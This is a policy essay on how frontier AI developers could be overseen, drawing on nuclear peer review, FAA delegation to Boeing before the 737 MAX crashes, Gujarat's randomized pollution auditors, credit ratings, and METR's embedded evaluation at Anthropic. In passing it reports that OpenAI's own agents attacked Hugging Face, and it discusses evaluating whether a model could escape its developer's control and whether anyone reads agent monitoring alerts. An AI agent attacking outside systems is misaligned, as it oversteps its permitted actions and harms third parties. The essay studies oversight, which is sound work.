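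Competition is the most serious obstacle to AI companies policing one another as nuclear utilities do. Utilities could tell one another how to run a reactor better without losing customers, and state regulators usually let them recover the cost of safety work from those customers. An AI developer that describes its safety methods to a rival may reveal how its model works, and one that delays a release may lose sales permanently. OpenAI dismissed Balesni, who had been working with other companies on safety commitments. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, no nuclear engineer would expect trouble for discussing safety with another plant. INPO survived when electricity markets became competitive, but by then it had existed for more than a decade, and power companies do not compete to build the most advanced reactor.

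The United States also has no regulator yet for developers to fear. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites the companies' voluntary commitments and their work with CAISI as parts of a safety system that already exists. But CAISI cannot close anything, and no one enforces the White House accord. A peer inspector who found a dangerous model could do little more than embarrass its developer, as under Responsible Care. If Congress passed any of the three bills, the inspector could warn an agency with the power to block the model.

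Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They draw on four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation, which has its own industry safety bodies, to argue that voluntary programs can make good use of companies' expertise. They still address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators. Several of the works that Hatz reviews also recommend a single public body with a clear mandate, and some would let private auditors do part of the checking under it.

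INPO's inspectors also had an advantage that the four conditions don't cover. They knew what a well-run reactor looked like because the navy had been running reactors for a quarter of a century. Nobody has yet run a very capable AI system safely for long enough to provide a similar example. Peer inspectors from other developers could check whether a company guards its model weights or reads its agents' logs, but they would be nearly as unsure as the company about whether a model is safe to release.

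## What aviation shows about delegating checks to the manufacturer

While INPO's inspectors come from other nuclear operators, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on employees of the company under inspection. Boeing employees carry out most of the checks that the law requires before a new Boeing aircraft may carry passengers. Flying became very safe while the FAA worked in roughly this way. Then two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months. Some of the employees who were supposed to act for the FAA had asked the right questions years earlier, but only within Boeing.

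### Why aviation companies asked for regulation

Before 1926 the federal government did not license civilian pilots or aircraft. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* describes airlines that faced a skeptical public and lacked liability insurance, airports, and marked routes. A federal license might reassure passengers and insurers, and the government could pay for beacons. According to an FAA history, industry leaders urged Congress to act because they believed the airplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action.

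Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government." Downs thinks this is not quite accurate, since manufacturers distrusted one another and often could not agree on what to ask for. Supporters of states' rights feared a federal takeover, and some congressmen thought the aviation bill gave the commerce secretary too much power.

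The Air Commerce Act required the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft, investigate accidents and mark out airways. It also required the department to promote air commerce. William MacCracken, a lawyer who had helped write the act, became the first regulator and issued the first rules on 31 December 1926.

The companies' reasons resemble Peltzman's argument that a trusted regulator can increase demand for a product. Favoritism came later, through subsidies. In 1930, after MacCracken returned to private practice, the postmaster general asked him to chair meetings with the large airlines about who would get airmail routes. Three companies received most of the contracts, and smaller ones complained that they had been treated unfairly. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr* recounts that the government canceled all the contracts in 1934.

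Airlines in 1926 needed public confidence before they could sell many tickets. That need explains frontier developers' requests for regulation less well than it explains the airlines', because the developers have found plenty of customers without a government certificate.

### The parts of the system

A manufacturer now needs a type certificate for an aircraft's design and a production certificate for its factory. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate. The FAA can ground every aircraft of a particular design if it finds a danger.

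An agency separate from the aviation regulator investigates accidents. In the 1930s the Commerce Department certified aircraft, ran the navigation beacons and investigated crashes, so it sometimes had to judge its own work. When a 1935 airliner crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting, the department mainly blamed the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the department. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board in 1967 and made it fully independent in 1974.

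The National Transportation Safety Board can't fine anyone or write rules, but it can criticize the FAA without admitting a mistake of its own. Like the FAA, it relies on the manufacturer's engineers, who join investigations because they know the aircraft, but it keeps the manufacturer's lawyers out and writes the conclusions itself.

Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood similar instructions and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's.

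The FAA started a reporting program the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA took it over in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing the reports and has no power to punish anyone. The FAA waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days and has no other violation in the past five years. This immunity doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The new state laws on AI incidents offer no such immunity, and they mostly concern reports by companies. A confidential system could also collect reports of near misses from individual engineers.

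In the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies also formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studies accident data and agrees on remedies that its members mostly adopt voluntarily. Simpson and colleagues consider such industry groups important to aviation's safety record.

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, a period that includes both MAX crashes. US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, while operating roughly 10 to 11 million flights a year. The US record worsened in January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

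Nobody can say precisely how much each part of the system contributed, because engines, radar and pilot training improved over the same decades. The figures are also weak evidence of how well the FAA has certified recent designs, since most aircraft flying in 2018 used designs it had approved much earlier.

### How the FAA delegates its checks

The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part of every aircraft, and a manufacturer's engineers know the design better. Aviation authorities around the world therefore delegate some of the work. The FAA has done so for more than 50 years, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. The process for a new design works roughly as follows:

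1. The manufacturer writes certification plans, which explain how it will show that each part of the aircraft meets the rules.
2. The FAA decides which plans to review itself. It is supposed to keep anything new or critical to safety and delegate the familiar, low-risk items.
3. Employees of the manufacturer, called authorized representatives, examine the tests and analyses for the delegated items. They decide on the FAA's behalf whether the aircraft complies.
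4. The FAA reviews some of their work, concentrating on the greatest risks, and issues the type certificate.

Under the older system, the FAA appointed representatives individually, and each regularly dealt with a contact at the agency. In 2005, the FAA created a program, fully introduced by 2009, that let experienced manufacturers choose and manage their own representatives with little FAA involvement. Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 representatives, whose questions to the FAA generally went through Boeing managers.

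This spared the FAA's engineers many inquiries but cut them off from warnings. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives used to know "we'd lose our livelihood" if they did not make the decisions the FAA would. The FAA could still remove a representative, but it rarely did, and one such case took more than three years.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, only 24 of them engineers. That was roughly one engineer for every 60 representatives. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

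### What Boeing knew and what it told the FAA

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. It wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. If the FAA required that training, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million for Southwest alone.

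The MAX had larger engines, placed differently on the wing, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

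| Date | Inside Boeing | What Boeing told the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. | Nothing about this test |
| June 2013 | Employees worried that calling MCAS new could bring "greater certification and training impact". | That MCAS was an addition to the existing speed trim system, though some documents also called it new |
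| December 2015 | A representative asked whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. | Nothing about the question |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful version that worked at lower speeds. | Flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers did not |
| June 2016 | A representative raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings. | Nothing about the concerns |

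Boeing never submitted certification documents on the 2016 change that made MCAS more powerful, according to an inspector general's report covered by AINonline (2020). Hours after managers approved the change, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the change, and the House committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

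In November 2016, after using a simulator, Forkner wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Two months later he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from another training document. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had kept him uninformed.

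Boeing told the committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA over many years, by name and as a new system. The committee accepts that the FAA received information about MCAS but objects to how Boeing described it. An international panel commissioned by the FAA found that the information was so fragmented, and spread among such disconnected groups, that staff struggled to see what it meant. Even Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX said that when he approved the stronger version of MCAS, he did not know that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

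The FAA had meanwhile delegated more of its checks to Boeing, from 28 of 87 certification plans in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA had reserved the right to review MCAS itself but handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

A regulator that can review only 12 of 91 plans would miss any particular plan 87% of the time if it chose at random. To choose better, it needs to know which systems are new and dangerous, and the FAA depended heavily on Boeing's description for that.

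### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the motor that moved the tail, and they landed safely. The captain did not report this step. The next day the same aircraft took off with a different crew, and MCAS pushed its nose down more than 20 times before it crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

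The FAA and Boeing sent instructions to pilots within days, but did not mention MCAS at first. FAA certification engineers then examined the software in detail for the first time. In December, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a correction. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing redesigned the software, with a target date of 12 April 2019.

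On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. By then the FAA knew what MCAS could do, so missing documents alone can't explain its decision to keep the aircraft flying after the first crash.

### What the inquiries found

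The House committee published its findings in September 2020, after an 18-month investigation by its Democratic staff. It blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions, commercial pressure and concealment, and attributed the FAA's weak oversight to "regulatory capture".

The public clearly lost, but the evidence of industry influence is mixed. The committee documented FAA managers overruling their own experts in Boeing's favor on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787. But many FAA engineers never learned enough about MCAS to object to it.

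Industry's influence on the delegation system itself is easier to trace. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to improve certification in consultation with industry. A committee co-led by FAA manager Ali Bahrami and a Boeing employee made recommendations, and the FAA responded in part by expanding delegation. Bahrami left the FAA for an aerospace trade association in 2013 and returned in 2017 to lead the agency's aviation safety staff. The FAA's unions warned in February 2017 that audits after certification were unlikely to catch unsafe designs.

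In a survey of FAA safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the agency's certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the safety staff answered the survey, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, separately found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. This makes the House findings harder to dismiss as partisan. It also means the influence continued after the crashes, when the FAA had strong reason to be careful.

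### Reforms and the return of delegation

Congress changed the law in December 2020:

- The FAA must approve each new representative at large aircraft manufacturers and assign agency staff to advise them.
- Companies may not interfere with representatives, who may contact the FAA directly.
- Manufacturers must disclose systems that can change an aircraft's path without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature.

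These changes address specific failures in the MAX case, but Boeing still pays the representatives. AINonline's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that the inspector general still found it unclear whether the FAA could identify future safety problems in Boeing's delegated unit. In 2024, an expert panel required by Congress concluded that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and layoffs.

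In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that should have held it in place. The FAA limited production of the MAX, and in September 2025 it sought fines of $3,139,319 for violations around the time of the blowout, according to American Machinist. The proposed fines were a small fraction of the price of one aircraft. The FAA alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve an aircraft that the representative thought did not comply. The representative's judgment was sound, but the reform had not stopped Boeing employees from applying this kind of pressure.

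The FAA has gradually returned some certification work to Boeing. It had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In May 2025, it granted a three-year renewal of Boeing's general authority to perform delegated work. In September 2025, the FAA and Boeing began issuing certificates for some aircraft on alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) said that both had produced comparable findings on production quality, and it let Boeing issue certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026.

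Alternating weeks was a sensible way to test delegation, because the agency could compare the company's inspectors with its own. But the comparison could easily miss rare faults. Suppose each side certified 200 aircraft, and Boeing's representatives missed a dangerous defect on one aircraft in 500. There would be a 67% chance that they missed none in their 200. The test was also limited to inspecting finished aircraft, which is easier than judging whether a new design is safe.

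### Whether the model would work for AI

In June 2026, Amodei called for AI models to face rigorous testing like cars, airplanes or drugs (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*). But aviation regulators have settled engineering standards to apply. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites DO-178C, which requires developers to document aviation software so that reviewers can trace it through its life. The paper argues that such requirements have helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability.

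Software standards did not prevent the MAX crashes, because MCAS largely did what Boeing had programmed it to do. Boeing's mistake was to rely on one sensor and expect pilots to react quickly. An AI regulator would face similar mistakes in developers' assumptions, and would not have comparable engineering standards. A model's behavior comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can trace most of them to a written requirement.

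Aircraft accidents are also visible and limited in scale. Investigators can examine the wreckage and recorders, and authorities can ground the remaining aircraft. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA identified the fault but acted on it too slowly. OpenAI, by contrast, took about a week to realize that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Nobody can withdraw a model from use once others have copied its weights. Aviation became safe partly by learning from thousands of fatal accidents, and that would be an unacceptable way to learn about catastrophic AI.

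An AI regulator would still depend on company experts at least as much as the FAA does. The FAA had about five years to study the MAX and decades of experience with earlier 737s. AI developers release models several times a year, and the people who trained a new model hold much of the knowledge about it. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers run the safety tests and the agency repeat a sample of them.

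The MAX case suggests that using company experts is less dangerous than letting the company control what they tell the regulator. Boeing's representatives identified both MCAS's reliance on one sensor and its repeated activation. The international panel thought that if FAA staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a closer study, which would probably have revealed the danger. An AI regulator would need its own specialists to recognize such a warning, and company experts would need to be able to contact them without a manager's permission.

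An AI regulator would also have to decide which AI models count as new. The 737 MAX was the twelfth version of a 1967 design, and the FAA exempted it from having a modern system for alerting pilots to faults after Boeing argued that adding one would be impractical and expensive. The Columbian reports that the inspector general found the certification process inadequate for new systems added to older aircraft models. AI developers often build a new version from an existing model. If a developer could call a large gain in capability a minor update, the regulator might delegate the tests it most needed to see.

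## Who should choose, pay and place the evaluators

Boeing's representatives depend on Boeing for their salaries. Most AI proposals rely on outside evaluators instead, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. But outside evaluators can also depend on the company they examine. In most industries that use private auditors, the company being audited chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it the next year. Lenient auditors therefore take clients from strict ones, even without any explicit agreement to be lenient. A field experiment in India measured the effect of this arrangement and tested an alternative in which someone else chose and paid the auditors.

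### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to hire certified auditors, who visit three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The state's pollution board recertified each audit team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor that filed a false report could lose its certificate.

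Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors had evidently skipped some of the measurements. The board only skimmed the reports, and factory owners sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits because the board ignored the findings.

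The economists and the board took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
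4. In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on how closely its readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these were just below the limit, where they probably attracted less attention than a spotless result would have. The new rules reduced the rate of false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the usual variation between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

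Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully at plants that had not hired them. An audit's honesty therefore depended a good deal on the terms of the job, not only on which firm did it.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat measurements are a threat to dishonest auditors, since an auditor who invented ten readings would face an 89% chance of a college rechecking at least one. But they would deter auditors less if plants still chose them, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

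Honest reports reduced pollution only because the board acted on them. It could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. American chemical companies made outside certification compulsory in their Responsible Care program, but no regulator enforced the program's codes, and certification had no significant effect on accidents.

Critics of Anthropic's October draft bill complained that it would not require evaluators to have a license. Licensing would help, but in Gujarat it did not produce honest audits while plants hired their own auditors, even when combined with forced rotation and the threat of disqualification.

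### Credit ratings before 2008

The credit rating agencies had the same conflict on a much larger scale. Before the financial crisis, the banks that assembled mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that graded the securities, and could take their business to a more generous agency. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006, according to the commission Congress set up to investigate the crisis.

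Part of this was honest error, since many people with no ratings to sell also misjudged the housing market. But two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that the conflict of interest mattered too. John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and that the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed most where the company-paid agency seemed to have the most business at stake, a pattern that honest error alone would not produce.

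In 2010 the Senate voted to create a board that would assign agencies to rate new securities of this kind. The final law replaced the board with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the system. When Duflo and colleagues published their results in 2013, they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of private auditors. A rich industry with a lot to lose from strict audits will probably fight such a reform, and frontier developers are now among the richest companies in the world.

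### Assigning evaluators to AI developers

Anthropic's June framework would require each frontier developer to engage at least one qualified evaluator, which would publish a review of the company's tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and ensure they had funding and access to models. To copy Gujarat, a government would also have to choose each developer's evaluator. It could keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign them to developers at random, rate them by repeating some of their tests, and give less work to those whose results it could not reproduce.

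Finding evaluators would be harder than paying them. A levy of 0.1% of revenue on a company with annual revenue of $68 billion would raise $68 million, enough to pay for 136 evaluators at $500,000 each. But while Gujarat had more willing auditors than it needed, only a few organizations can test a frontier model for risks such as biological ones. Even a random choice between only two organizations would prevent a developer from dismissing the stricter one.

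When tests are repeated, two laboratories that measure the same chemical in the same wastewater should get about the same number, but two evaluators who judge whether a model might escape its developer's control could honestly reach opposite conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that plans for auditing are premature because nobody has settled methods for measuring this risk and companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could prove false. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wants companies to publish the evidence itself so that researchers can develop standards.

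A government could begin by having evaluators check claims that can be checked again, such as whether the developer ran the test it described, whether repeating the test gives the same result, and whether anyone reads the alerts from the system that monitors the developer's agents. These checks would expose evaluators who had not done the work, but they would not establish that a model is safe.

### Levels of access and assurance

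An honest evaluator can still reach the wrong conclusion if it has too little information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

- At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly speak about a particular system.
- At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, take less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
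- Levels 3 and 4 would leave still fewer assumptions unchecked. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organizationally, so a determined company could still mislead its auditors even in a good level 2 audit. A level 1 audit could satisfy a law that requires only "an independent audit", which is a reason to specify in the law what access auditors must have.

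Under the proposal, auditors could examine a model's internal workings and training, the company's allocation of computing power, and records of decisions, and could interview staff. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under strict secrecy agreements. Each conclusion would come with conditions and lapse once they were no longer met, because a model can change within days of an audit.

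To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modeled on the nonprofit that a 2002 law created to oversee the auditors of American public companies. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. Several of the authors work for organizations that assess AI companies and could gain from mandatory audits, though the proposed restrictions would also apply to their employers.

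### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Evaluators who visit only before a release miss earlier incidents and weaknesses in the company's own procedures. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, but the example supports it regardless.

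Before Anthropic offered this kind of access, evaluators worked under tighter limits. For a September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

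On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. By Anthropic's own standard, an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates.

METR employs the six-person team and is funded by donations, although AI companies also give it access and let it use their models for free. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has Anthropic equipment and workspace. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, which is a useful assurance after OpenAI dismissed employees.

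The publication terms are better than those of most private audits. Anthropic gave up any right to veto METR's reports, according to a Ukrainian article on the arrangement (Sizov, 2026). It can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

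### What METR has reported from inside Anthropic

A larger METR study came out three weeks later, on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

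METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. The agreement for this study let the company redact any non-public information, a much broader right than Anthropic had described in October. METR could at least disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

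Anthropic explained that the missing material could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason not to publish it, since sharing a faster way to train models would defeat the purpose of pacing, but it does not explain why no public official should see it. When Liam Byrne, chair of a House of Commons committee, asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the full report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Brundage and colleagues would send unredacted audits to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A law could name an agency that must always receive them.

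Anthropic also dropped a planned check midway through the study. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. That division bears directly on any promise to slow down for safety, and an evaluator with a legal right to the records could have insisted on seeing them.

METR has nevertheless been willing to criticize Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

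METR's access also exposed a difference between what Anthropic published and what it believed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version of the company's August report said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was not false, so only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the problem.

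*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR's staff also have close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR acknowledges, and it works from a research center that hosts some of the companies' employees. An accountant with some of these ties would have to withdraw from an audit. One member of the November team had received a job offer from Anthropic, which they declined. METR disclosed the offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work.

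The criticism about authority seems to me the strongest of these, and METR's own words support it.

Bot Mutiny notes METR's warning that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR takes no fee, so it avoids the conflict of interest that corrupted the Gujarat audits, but it still needs a company's permission to do its work.

### Examiners inside the banks

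Amodei offers bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators, because government supervisors sometimes work inside banks alongside employees. These supervisors have much more power than METR, including a legal right to the bank's records. Even so, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which helps supervise Wall Street's largest banks, has a discouraging record.

In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how the New York Fed's supervisors had performed before the financial crisis. Beim's report described examiners who deferred to the banks, partly because they relied on bankers' goodwill to get information quickly. It also described employees who were afraid to contradict their superiors. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up.

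Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. The Fed dismissed her after about seven months, during which she had secretly recorded many hours of meetings. ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014. In one, a senior supervisor called a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". His team raised it with Goldman only gently, and afterward a colleague worried about discouraging Goldman from sharing such information. Segarra said her superiors had also pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy.

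The New York Fed rejected Segarra's account and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without settling the facts. She had a grievance, and a few excerpts chosen from many hours of recordings can mislead. But the caution on the recordings closely resembles what Beim had heard from other employees two years before she arrived.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by the economists Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, compares how leniently federal and state examiners judged the same American banks, many of which they take turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. More lenient state regulators were associated with more bank failures, and the economists linked the leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to having fewer resources.

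Taking turns would work well for embedded evaluators too. If METR and another organization alternated every six months, a large difference between their reports would be a sign that one of them had become too comfortable or too harsh. The main drawback is that the incoming evaluators would need time to learn how the company works.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Can the company end it? |
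|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Yes |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | No |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | The issuer | The issuer | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Yes |
| New York Fed examiners | The Federal Reserve | The Federal Reserve | No |

METR has an advantage over the bank examiners because it publishes its findings. Bank examinations are confidential, and the public heard those meetings only because Segarra taped them.

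### Experts in government and the revolving door

A government needs its own experts to tell a good evaluation from a bad one, but hiring more inspectors does not guarantee better results. In Gujarat, the same economists ran a second experiment that gave randomly chosen plants extra government inspections, and pollution barely changed. The board was already using its judgment to visit the worst polluters, and the extra visits mostly went to other plants. An AI agency would likewise gain more from a few people who can judge what to inspect than from a large staff following a checklist.

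Many of those people would come from the developers and might want to go back. The evidence on this revolving door is mixed. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill. But Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the revolving door explained the leniency of state bank examiners.

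An official who approves AI models could please a future employer by quietly approving its models, much as a patent examiner can by granting patents. A lawyer, by contrast, can impress a future employer by winning a hard case in public. A waiting period before joining a developer therefore makes sense for the AI official, and the agency could pay the person's salary in the meantime. A long ban on the agency hiring from developers would do more harm, because it would exclude many of the people who understand the models.

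### Public money for research

Evaluators also need research that does not depend on the companies. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies of drugs and medical devices sponsored by the manufacturer reached favorable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Some of that difference may be due to companies choosing to study their more promising products rather than to bias, but the pattern is still a concern in a field where developers supply much of the funding.

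Public grants could pay for staff and computing power. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI, and a grant of that size would have cheaply removed its dependence on them. But grants cannot buy access to a closed model, so a government would have to require developers to give access to researchers it had approved.

### Giving public-interest groups a seat

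In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed adding a public-interest group as a third party alongside the company and its regulator. The group would receive all the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same power to sue or prosecute. A company that had won over the regulator would have to win over the group as well. Since a company might manage that too, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for the role.

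American coal mines offer a partial test, because federal law lets miners' representatives accompany government inspectors. Alison Morantz compared underground mines between 1993 and 2010 and estimated that unionized mines had 29% to 83% fewer deaths than similar mines without a union. Unions also bargain over safety and protect members who complain, so accompanying inspectors can explain only part of the difference. Miners also bear the danger themselves, and few outside groups know a frontier model as well as miners know their mine.

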